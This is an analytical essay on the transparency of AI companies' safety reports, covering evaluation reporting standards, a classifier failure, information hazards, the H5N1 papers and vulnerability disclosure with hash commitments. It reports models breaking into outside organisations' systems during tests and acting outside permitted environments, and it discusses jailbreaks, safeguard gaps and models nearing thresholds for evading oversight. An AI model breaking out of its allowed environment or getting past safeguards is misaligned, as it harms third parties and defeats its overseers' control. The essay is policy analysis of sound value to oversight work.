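Suppose a ministry publishes all its contracts for five years, and careful researchers find no change in prices, corruption or public trust. An instrumentalist should then think less of publishing contracts, but not necessarily of openness in general, since the failure of a scheme in one country is little evidence about hygiene grades in another. She may also point out that the researchers measured only three outcomes over five years, and that a journalist might find something important in the sixth. But if she always appeals to another unmeasured benefit, her case no longer depends on results in the way she claims.

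*Critiques of transparency* (2022) lists several costs of transparency that people tend to forget, such as removing private details, turning messy internal records into something outsiders can read, and answering the questions that follow. According to the chapter, comparing these costs with the benefits makes sense to the degree that access to information is instrumental, but cost is irrelevant to the extent that access is a right. The second claim goes too far. If people's right to information gives the state a reason to provide it, but one that other reasons can outweigh, then cost still matters. A hospital that would have to close a ward to answer every request, for example, has a strong reason to answer fewer.

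The null result doesn't count against someone who thinks the ministry owes citizens access to its contracts, or that openness is part of what entitles it to spend their money, because neither view implies that prices will fall. Critics object that if no evidence could ever count against a disclosure requirement, its defenders could demand any amount of useless paperwork. Critics have particular reason to be suspicious when campaigners promise cleaner government to get a law passed and start talking about rights only after the results disappoint.

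For at least some disclosures, the defenders can rightly answer that the duty to disclose doesn't depend on the effects that field experiments measure. If an experiment showed that telling defendants the charges against them made no difference to verdicts, nobody would conclude that courts could stop telling them. But this answer works for criminal charges because there is a strong independent argument that defendants are owed this information. The defenders need an argument of that kind for disclosing the ministry's contracts too, and they can't get one from the fact that the evidence hasn't refuted them.

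They also have to consider evidence of harm. The heart patients whom surgeons turned away lost something important, and a duty to publish death rates would have to be weighed against that loss.

Some null results should also worry people who hold non-instrumental views of transparency. If a ministry publishes contracts that citizens cannot find or understand, it has failed to give them the information it supposedly owes them, as well as wasted its money. A null result leaves these views unaffected only if people had the information and could understand it.

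## What published AI safety reports let outsiders find out

A company that calls its new model safe enough to release may mean that the model can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, or that it could but safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, will prevent it. To check the first claim, an outsider needs to know how the company tested the model and which results would have counted as dangerous. To check the second, she needs to know whether the safeguards work and are switched on. The best-known measure of AI companies' openness provides little of this information.

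### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a Stanford-led team has scored developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the drop may be due to the team changing some of the questions and adding developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, rather than to companies becoming more secretive.

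Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's file on one company, shows how the marking works. A company gets one point or none for each question. The first 18 questions concern training data. Anthropic got three points, for describing how it acquires data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out, and for telling users how it may use their conversations. It got none for the amount of data, the languages in the data or the companies that license it, mostly because Anthropic calls this information proprietary.

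On some questions, a company can also earn the point by explaining why it can't answer. For example, a developer gets the point about payments for licensed data if it says its contracts forbid disclosing them, which is a small instance of second-order publicity. The researchers refused Anthropic this point because it hadn't mentioned any contract. The answer recorded for Anthropic on the sources of licensed data adds that disclosing them "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". Someone who values openness only for its results could accept that as an excuse, but it earns no credit in the index.

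The index records only whether a company has answered a question, not whether the answer is true or the model is safe. A developer could describe its training data in full and still release a model that helps people make weapons. Readers have to look at the results of dangerous capability evaluations for evidence about that risk.

### Strong results and unexplained verdicts

In 2025 OpenAI published the results of four tests of how much its o3 model knew about biology and laboratory troubleshooting. On one of them, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was close to "saturation", meaning that it was becoming too easy to be useful for comparing strong models. On the other three, o3 matched human experts or did substantially better. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and so had not reached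 its "High" threshold.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objected that OpenAI never explained how it got from these scores to this verdict, or what scores would have changed its mind. OpenAI's conclusion assumes that a model can equal experts on such tests and still be little use to a novice. That may be true, since someone who answers written questions about a failed experiment may be a poor guide for a beginner who has to keep cells alive for weeks. A commenter defended the companies' high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that current tests don't require long memory or learning on the job. But if OpenAI relied on this reasoning, the scores did little to support its verdict, and readers needed to see whatever did.

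Stein-Perlman found the same gap elsewhere. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without saying how a person would have done on them. Anthropic had said that one biology test could no longer rule out danger because it was too easy, but omitted this from its next report.

Low scores can be just as hard to interpret, because they may reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. Meta reported weak results on some cyber tests, and other researchers raised the score on one set from 5 to 100 per cent by running the model better. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, though METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the two figures were not directly comparable.

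Reported success rates also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds on one try in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker who can recognise a working attack cares about the 65 per cent, but a company that allows one attempt will report 10 per cent. DeepMind at first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated with several attempts and got about 0.72.

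Stein-Perlman admits that he picked striking examples, because the public information doesn't allow a systematic study. The models are also old by now. OpenAI's announcement about Astra did better on the main point, since it stated the definition of "Critical" and compared the results with it. OpenAI also had an easier case to make, because one working attack is enough to show that a model can attack. It is harder to show that a model can't, since even a hundred failures may only mean that nobody has yet prompted it in the right way.

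### The STREAM reporting standard

The most detailed attempt to fix such reports comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard asks a developer to report:

- what danger each test is relevant to, which results would rule that danger in or out, and a sample question with the model's response
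- how many questions the test has, how graders marked the answers, and whether they agreed with one another
- which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were active, and how testers tried to get the best out of it
- average and best scores, the uncertainty in them, and how results changed under other conditions
- how people did on the same test and who they were, or why a human comparison would not make sense
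- what the company concluded, what would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, and whether anyone disagreed

Several of these requirements address specific faults in earlier reports. OpenAI had turned the multiple-choice questions of a published test, ProtocolQA, into open-ended ones to make them harder. Unless a company documents such changes, readers who compare its score with published ones won't know that the tests differed. Some companies tested only models that already had safeguards, so readers could mistake a refusal for an inability and badly underestimate what the model could do if someone later found a jailbreak. Others wrote that a model scored above the human average without saying whether the humans were professors or first-year students.

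Under the standard, a company should also report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. Readers would be right to trust a rushed verdict less. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they suggest that the company show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

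If OpenAI had followed the standard for o3, it would have had to say what result would have shown that the model was dangerous. Biologists could then have debated whether that threshold was right. But the standard covers only reporting, so a company can fully describe a bad test, and readers still have to trust its figures. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests as a warning. Researchers uncovered that fraud, which no checklist would have exposed, by driving the cars with measuring equipment attached. They could do this because anyone could get a Volkswagen. Outsiders can test a released model in a similar way, as they did with Meta's, but they can't test a model that a company keeps for itself or see everywhere the company uses it.

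### Arguing with a risk report

Readers can dispute more in a risk report than in a table of scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, makes numbered claims about the danger from the company's models and lists ways those claims could be wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went through the report's 186 pages and disputed many of the claims one at a time.

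Mowshowitz criticized, among other things, Anthropic's estimate of the chance that a well-resourced group would make and use a biological weapon far worse than any known disease. Anthropic multiplied three probabilities: a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given group would try, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident. For a single group, the product ranges from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per decade. For ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the estimates that Mowshowitz quotes.

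Mowshowitz thought the estimate of use much too low, given how often dangerous things escape by accident. He also objected to treating the top of the range as a cautious estimate when the model behind it was so uncertain. Anthropic may have good replies. Because it published the numbers, a reader who doubts one of them can replace it and see how much the answer changes, which nobody could do with OpenAI's verdict on o3.

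The report left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had assumed that Anthropic would present its best arguments and had expected them to be stronger. An outsider with no access to the company can therefore use its report to disagree with its conclusion, but not to discover that one of the report's factual claims is wrong.

### The classifiers that were not running

The August report disclosed a mistake of that kind. Since May 2025, Anthropic had released some of its models with classifiers, programs that read an exchange and block it if it looks like help with a biological weapon. Contractors also talk to the company's models and rate the answers on its human feedback platforms. The classifiers did not run on any of that traffic until April 2026, as The Next Web reported. Over those eleven months, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

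A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the system neither recorded suspicious exchanges nor sent them for review. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

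To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the weakness. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, reviewers read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

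This is only partly reassuring. If the model that did the first search missed a dangerous conversation, nobody would have read it, and a careful attacker might have phrased his questions innocently. A more specific weakness is that reviewers read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. In its footnote, Anthropic named a red-teaming job as a way for an attacker to gain access, so a transcript from a red-teaming exercise could still be an attacker's work. Readers can raise this objection because Anthropic published the breakdown instead of reporting only that a thorough review had found no misuse.

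This discovery led Anthropic to revise its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" in February to low but not negligible. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Readers can't tell how large the change is because, as Mowshowitz remarks, the labels don't seem to have strict definitions. Anthropic thought the discovery made it more likely that other failures of the same kind existed.

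Nobody could have learned this from public documents in February. Anthropic published its report that month while the classifiers were still off, and the report gave the more reassuring rating. A reader could have checked every inference in it without finding the mistake, which was in what the company believed about its own systems. METR reviewed part of that report with access to redacted passages, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerned a different risk. Testers who tried to get past the classifiers on Anthropic's public products would have found them running.

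The contractors were best placed to notice the gap. One of them might have seen the model answer a question about pathogens that the public version would refuse, but she would have had little reason to think this was a mistake, since some of her colleagues were paid to ask such questions. A vendor's employee, a leaker or an inspector with a right to see the raw traffic might have found the gap, but no outsider is known to have done so.

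Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the developer does. In April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, a model that was not public. Clubic reports that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it within 90 minutes. By then it had been open for several weeks. Some of the people involved knew they were doing something forbidden, and one of them could talk, whereas in the classifier case perhaps nobody knew anything was wrong.

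So outsiders probably learned of the failure only because Anthropic told them, and Mowshowitz thinks it revealed more than it had to. He had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind. He had expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected to hear about them. He added that this was good news only if Anthropic was not leaving out worse ones. Readers can't tell from the report whether it was, because a company that discloses all five of its failures looks the same as one that discloses five of fifty. Rules Anthropic published in April 2026 have since allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, to ask for an outside review of these reports, but it did not ask for one in August.

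### A report of 217 pages

In autumn 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. The company said it had expanded its reporting because the risks of increasingly capable models called for "greater transparency and accountability to the public". Mowshowitz welcomed the length but found the result frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a reported score meant.

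The report's comparisons were part of the problem. It compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some places and with Gemini 3.1 Pro in others, and Mowshowitz thought Google had chosen between them so that Argon always came out ahead. A school could mislead parents with true figures in the same way, by comparing its maths results with last year's and its reading results with those of two years ago. Google also wrote that tests by its red teams had "satisfied required launch thresholds", but readers can't learn from this what the model had to do to pass. Google kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets.

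These are one reader's complaints, and a specialist might understand scores that he could not. But he has read many such reports from the leading companies, and few members of the public would do better. The most important finding was also the easiest to understand. Google could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the company's thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks, for dangerous biological information and for evading human oversight. Google had already said in the short model card's summary that it could not rule out several thresholds. The other 200 pages were supposed to let readers judge whether Google had reached the right conclusion and responded well. Where readers can't interpret the scores, those pages add to what Heald calls nominal transparency but not to effective transparency.

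### Who reads these reports, and what they do

Most people who hear about a risk report hear about it from journalists. The Next Web observed that Axios and most other outlets led their coverage of Anthropic's August report with the higher rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It thought the classifier failure was more serious. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) led with the news that Anthropic had a more capable model it did not plan to release. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covered three kinds of risk, all of which Anthropic regarded as potentially catastrophic. The SiliconANGLE journalist, who had a few hours to deal with 186 pages, told readers that there were two, one catastrophic and one made up of smaller hazards.

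*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outsider's guide to one of the three risks, is a sign of how much work it takes to understand these documents. It leaves out the other two risks because Anthropic's arguments about them are less formal. One of those two is chemical and biological weapons, the area where the classifier failure occurred.

Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment before publication. The model had access to much of the company's internal messaging, as well as confidential documents and source code, and it finished in 24 minutes. According to Clubic, it called the section an honest account of what Anthropic believed but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts justified. No outside reader had comparable access. But the reviewer was one of the models whose safety was in question, and Anthropic had chosen it, so outsiders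 have reason to want another opinion.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company in August to ask for the logs and for answers to a series of questions. Anthropic replied but did not send the logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. Anthropic had told him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents, but he replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs.

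Casar would not have known what to ask without the disclosure. It let him demand an explanation and say publicly that he had not received one, which is part of accountability. But one member of Congress can't compel a company to answer, and Casar's letter did not mention the biological classifiers.

There is little evidence that these reports change decisions. In 2025, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much effect even on the companies that produced them. Readers who think a lab has underestimated the risk of a pandemic can't avoid that risk by switching to another lab, the way a family that reads a bad report on a care home can choose a different home.

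The clearest change came when a competitor acted on a company's disclosure of an incident. The earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins happened in April 2026, but the company did not notice it for about three months. It began searching its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and found the break-ins among 141,006 test runs. Mowshowitz says that events at OpenAI prompted the search. Cotra's argument that companies learn from one another's publications would predict this. Anthropic's staff could act at once because they had their own transcripts to search.

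## What dangerous capability disclosures could give to misusers

People who want to do harm may read an AI company's safety report. If the company reports that a model can break into hospital computers, a journalist may ask how it plans to prevent this, while a criminal may look for a way to get access to the model. How much each gains depends on which part of the evidence the company publishes.

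The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways in which true information can cause harm, without trying to estimate how common or serious those harms are. Three of his types matter most for evaluation reports:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
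- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible.
- An attention hazard comes from drawing people's attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public.

Disclosing facts that are already on the internet can still help someone cause harm, because it can draw his attention to the most useful ones. This is called an attention hazard, and people who defend a disclosure because the facts are already public overlook it. Someone who wants to cause harm has many ways to try and doesn't know which would work best. A published list of a country's worst weaknesses would save him the search, even if every item had already appeared in a newspaper.

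Clumsy secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An AI company could make a similar mistake by publishing a biology score for nine models and leaving it out for the tenth, because readers will guess why. To avoid this, the company has to decide in advance what it will publish about every model, whatever the results.

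### The layers of an evaluation report

A dangerous capability evaluation produces several kinds of evidence: the fact that a model crossed a threshold, its score, the test's design and items, the methods testers used to draw out the capability, the transcripts, and the known weaknesses in the safeguards.

Researchers consider some of these layers more sensitive than others. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities following a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades what companies might show to outside evaluators. A company can vet evaluators and bind them to secrecy, so a warning about showing them something applies more strongly to publishing it. But some of these warnings concern trade secrets,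 and losing a trade secret does not in itself harm the public.

When a company announces that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, a regulator knows to ask about safeguards, and a hospital can bring forward its software updates. Song and colleagues suggest that a company or country may benefit from telling others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, because others can then help reduce the risk. But a misuser also learns from the announcement that the model is worth stealing or trying to jailbreak. This knowledge is an idea hazard, though if the model is on sale, the misuser could have learned the same thing by trying it.

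With a score, outsiders can compare the model with earlier ones and with the company's threshold. Misusers can make the same comparison and choose the best model for their purpose. A breakdown by task helps them more than a total does, because they can also see which tasks would waste their time.

Describing a test's design, including the number of tasks, how graders marked them and how people did on them, helps overseers a great deal and carries very little risk. A biologist can use the description to spot a badly designed test, but knowing that two experts marked each answer doesn't help a criminal answer the questions. The exception is the reasoning behind the choice of tasks. If a company explained that it tests one stage of a weapons project because most attempts fail there, attackers would learn where to concentrate their efforts.

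Outsiders who can see the test items can check whether the questions are hard enough and the official answers correct. The answers are usually more dangerous than the questions, because an expert has already checked them. Publishing even harmless items could let developers game the test, so Song and colleagues want test materials kept secure. The STREAM standard calls for a sample question, which gives readers some idea of the test without spoiling it.

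Details of the methods testers use to draw out an ability can help both overseers and misusers. Outsiders need to know how hard the testers tried before they can rely on a low score, but a method that gets the most out of a model for a tester may do the same for a criminal. Song and colleagues warn that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, rather than just testing them, could be sensitive to share. Charnock and colleagues are concerned about the details of "scaffolding" (the software around a model that helps it use tools and carry out long tasks) and about the data that evaluators use to retrain a model.

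A company can describe the effort that went into a test without publishing the detailed methods. It might report that three specialists spent six weeks on the test, allowed the model up to 100 attempts at each task, and retrained it to stop refusing. The danger of publishing the methods also depends on the reader's access to the model. Instructions for retraining a model are useless to someone who can only type questions into a website, but they may be exactly what someone needs after downloading a model released for anyone to modify.

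Transcripts let outsiders catch mistakes that can't be seen from a score alone, such as a model solving a problem but losing the mark because it put the answer in the wrong format. Charnock and colleagues warn that transcripts might also reveal information about specific pathogens, scaffolding methods or weaknesses in safeguards, and that this could cause harm if it leaked.

Transcripts of successful attempts are the most dangerous, because they may contain a working attack. Transcripts of failures are often more useful to overseers, who can use them to judge whether a better tester would have got further. They still need careful review, because an attempt that fails at the last of ten steps may contain nine correct ones.

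Known weaknesses in safeguards are the most immediately useful kind of disclosure to a misuser, who can exploit them the same day. They are also important to overseers when a company's case for releasing a model depends on those safeguards. A company can often give overseers the failure rate without giving an example. Readers could learn from the refusal rate OpenAI published for Astra, for example, that some jailbreaks get through, but not which ones. Charnock and colleagues similarly put performance figures for safety filters in their middle level of disclosure to evaluators, and collections of prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards in the highest.

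A weakness also becomes much safer to publish once the company has fixed it. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological classifiers four months after closing it. If it had announced the gap while it was still open, attackers would have learned where to seek jobs in order to exploit it.

### Weighing the harm against the benefit

A simple model can help decide which layers to publish. In this model, the expected harm from a disclosure is *h* = *n* × *p* × *r* × *d*, where *n* is the number of capable readers with bad intentions, *p* is the chance that each of them acts on the disclosure, *r* is how much it raises that reader's chance of success, and *d* is the harm the reader would do if successful. The benefit is *b* = *c* × *a*, where *c* is the chance that outsiders catch an error because of the disclosure, and *a* is the harm that correcting the error would prevent.

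The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. If a disaster would do a million units of harm, and correcting an error in the company's assessment would make it two percentage points less likely, then correcting the error would avert 20,000 units of harm on average.

| | Test design | Transcripts of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capable ill-intentioned readers (*n*) | 200 | 200 |
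| Chance that each acts on it (*p*) | 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Rise in chance of success (*r*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harm if he succeeds (*d*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Added harm (*h*)** | **200** | **100,000** |
| Chance that outsiders catch an error (*c*) | 5 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Harm averted by correcting it (*a*) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| **Benefit (*b*)** | **1,000** | **600** |

With these numbers, the company should publish the test design and withhold the transcripts. The transcripts add less benefit because they would only help outsiders catch errors they would have missed after reading the design.

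Nobody knows the real values, and a large enough error in *r* would change either decision. For the test design, the harm would equal the benefit if *r* were five times larger than assumed. For the transcripts, *r* would have to be more than 160 times smaller. Reasonable people may therefore disagree about publishing the test design, but publishing the transcripts would be right only if the assumed *r* were far too large.

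The model leaves out several things. Disclosure can help defenders prepare, which adds to the benefit of helping critics find errors. If the same information is easy to find elsewhere, *r* will be close to zero, apart from any attention hazard. A company can publish a withheld file later but can't take back a published one, so there is some reason to wait when the numbers are very uncertain. A company that would be embarrassed if others saw its test design may also persuade itself that *n* is 2,000.

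The model is also instrumental, since it counts only effects. Someone who values openness for its own sake could add that value to the benefit, but it would have to be worth 99,400 units to justify publishing these transcripts. Someone who thinks the public has a right to information may refuse to weigh that right at all, though a right to know about a danger need not include a right to see a working attack.

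### The bird flu papers

Scientists faced this decision in 2011, after two teams with US government funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to model how influenza spreads between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier, who worked in the Netherlands, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent his to *Nature*.

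American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board could make recommendations but had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers only after removing key information needed to replicate the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that authorised researchers were to receive the full details.

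Removing the methods could reduce the data hazard, but it was too late to do much about the other hazards. Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Anyone looking for a dangerous line of research could now find this one, and the board's request gave the papers still more publicity.

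In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization's headquarters led to a letter from 22 scientists and public health officials calling for full publication. NSABB then considered revised versions of both papers. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further review and revision.

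One reason for the reversal was that the research now seemed less dangerous. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported that Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. In the model, *d* had fallen. The benefits also looked larger. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought the board had come to better understand what the work meant for public health. The NIH, the American government's medical research agency, said the research would help officials detect when H5N1 was becoming a threat to people and defend against it.

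The other reason was that, as board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths*, "they couldn't make redaction work". No good international mechanism existed for passing the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to provide one. A health official in a country where the virus was circulating might have needed the withheld methods and had no way to get them. The board could no longer treat restricted disclosure as an alternative to full publication, because in practice many of the people who needed the details would not get them.

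This makes the case weak evidence for openness in general. The board changed its view partly because of new facts, and a third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper as it stood. The public could not fully check the board's reasoning. According to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), the evidence included security information and unpublished data on the disease. But the case does show that people who plan to withhold dangerous details should first set up a working way to share them selectively.

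### Delaying disclosure until there is a fix

Software flaws are easier to deal with because someone can usually fix them. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes the details only after they have released a fix or a deadline has passed. By the time the public gets the information, it is less useful to attackers.

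Anthropic followed this practice when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws it had found, so Anthropic described only a few in detail and discussed others without naming the software.

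Anthropic was much more open about the other layers. It published test scores, including one showing that Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier model had managed two in several hundred attempts. It noted that this test left out some of the browser's normal defences. It also outlined how it had set the model to work, with instructions that were little more than a request to find a flaw in a program. The secrecy therefore covered the flaws themselves, and Anthropic relied on restricting access to the model to keep others from finding more. About 50 large companies and organisations had access, according to Quartz (2026).

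Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. To partly address this, they reported that contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic also published cryptographic commitments to some of the withheld findings.

A commitment of this kind is a short string of characters, called a hash, that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash, or find a different document with the same hash. The appendix to Anthropic's post lists 15 hashes, for attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, flaws in cryptography software and several other findings. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible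 for the software. Readers can then calculate the hash themselves and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April.

This is a precise form of second-order publicity, since Anthropic discloses that a secret exists and uses the hash to fix its content without revealing it. But until Anthropic publishes the document, the hash proves very little. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the files could be empty. Commitments prevent a company from inventing or altering its evidence afterwards, but they can't show that the evidence is good, and they work only if the company publishes it as promised.

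Outsiders have been able to check part of that promise. Anthropic later set up a public ledger of hashes for the flaws its models find. Nearly three weeks after the launch, VulnCheck, a security company, reported that ten findings were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still hidden. The April post had allowed up to 45 more days, so the delay did not necessarily break the promise. But VulnCheck could raise the question only because Anthropic had published the dates and the rule.

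Anthropic (2026) reported on 2 November that it had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and that it knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. The ledger then held 7,349 commitments. Each entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic has told the maintainer. Anthropic then adds the severity, and it names the software and the type of flaw once the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, which makes it harder to remove an embarrassing one unnoticed. The dates are not fully reliable, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and says a date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash.

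The small share of fixes is a problem for the whole practice, because delaying disclosure protects people only if someone repairs the software in the meantime. AI also makes the period after a fix more dangerous. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could turn a public notice of a flaw and the code that repaired it into a working attack without human help, which exposes anyone who has not yet installed the repair. To reduce this risk, Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after a fix, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will shorten its usual disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers, but some will miss it, and attackers may then learn of a flaw that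 nobody has repaired.

The lessons from software may not carry over to biology. A maintainer can fix a browser and send the fix to millions of people overnight, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute, and some people will never receive it. Waiting 90 days before publishing instructions for a dangerous virus would therefore achieve almost nothing. Nor could a company use a hash in quite the same way, because it could never safely publish the hashed document. A regulator with access to the document could check it against the hash, but everyone else would have to trust the regulator.

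The safeguards on an AI model are more like software in this respect. If testers find a prompt that gets past a filter, the developer can often block it and then describe the weakness. That doesn't work for a model that people have already downloaded, since the developer can't make them install the fix. Disclosure should depend on how quickly someone can remove the danger, so a report on one model might properly include last month's jailbreaks but permanently leave out a biology transcript.

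### How much evidence there is of harm

There is very little direct evidence on whether system cards have helped anyone misuse a model. Bostrom catalogued possible harms but did not measure them. Charnock and colleagues described what could happen if sensitive details leaked. The argument over the bird flu papers was also about what somebody might do with them.

Direct evidence would be hard to collect even if the harm were real. A criminal has no reason to say which report gave him an idea, and a company that catches him can see what he typed into its model but not what he read beforehand. Anthropic's own reports of malicious use show that some people misuse its models, but not that those people learned anything useful from a system card.

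This uncertainty affects some layers much more than others. A specialist can tell from a working attack on unpatched software what it would do, so no documented case is needed to know that it is dangerous. A company that refused to disclose how many questions were in its biology test, or who marked them, would find it much harder to explain how a criminal could use that information.

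## Redaction and restricted access: who sees what is withheld

A company that keeps a working attack out of its public report can still show it to chosen readers, such as employees, an outside reviewer or a regulator. The usual method is to write one full report, publish a redacted copy, and give those readers a fuller version.

Suppose a firm reports that its filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests, but the firm redacts the paragraph about the rest. The public can't tell whether that paragraph describes a jailbreak that criminals could copy or admits that the firm tested the filter for only one afternoon. A reviewer who has read the paragraph can say whether the redaction was justified without revealing what the paragraph says. How far people can rely on her depends on who chose her, what else the firm showed her and whether the firm can stop her from publishing.

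### Anthropic's redaction rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and aims to keep redactions to a minimum. It gives four reasons for removing material:

- legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other organisations
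- intellectual property, including trade secrets and details of how it trains its models
- public safety, where someone could use the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals

Anthropic writes that its reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" these. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief justification, though it warns that many justifications will be very general.

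Employees see more than the public does. At least 200 get the final report with nothing removed, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a version with few redactions. Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. An engineer who thinks the public version is misleading could therefore say so. But few people want to contradict their employer in public, and she might not be free to quote the passage that would prove her point.

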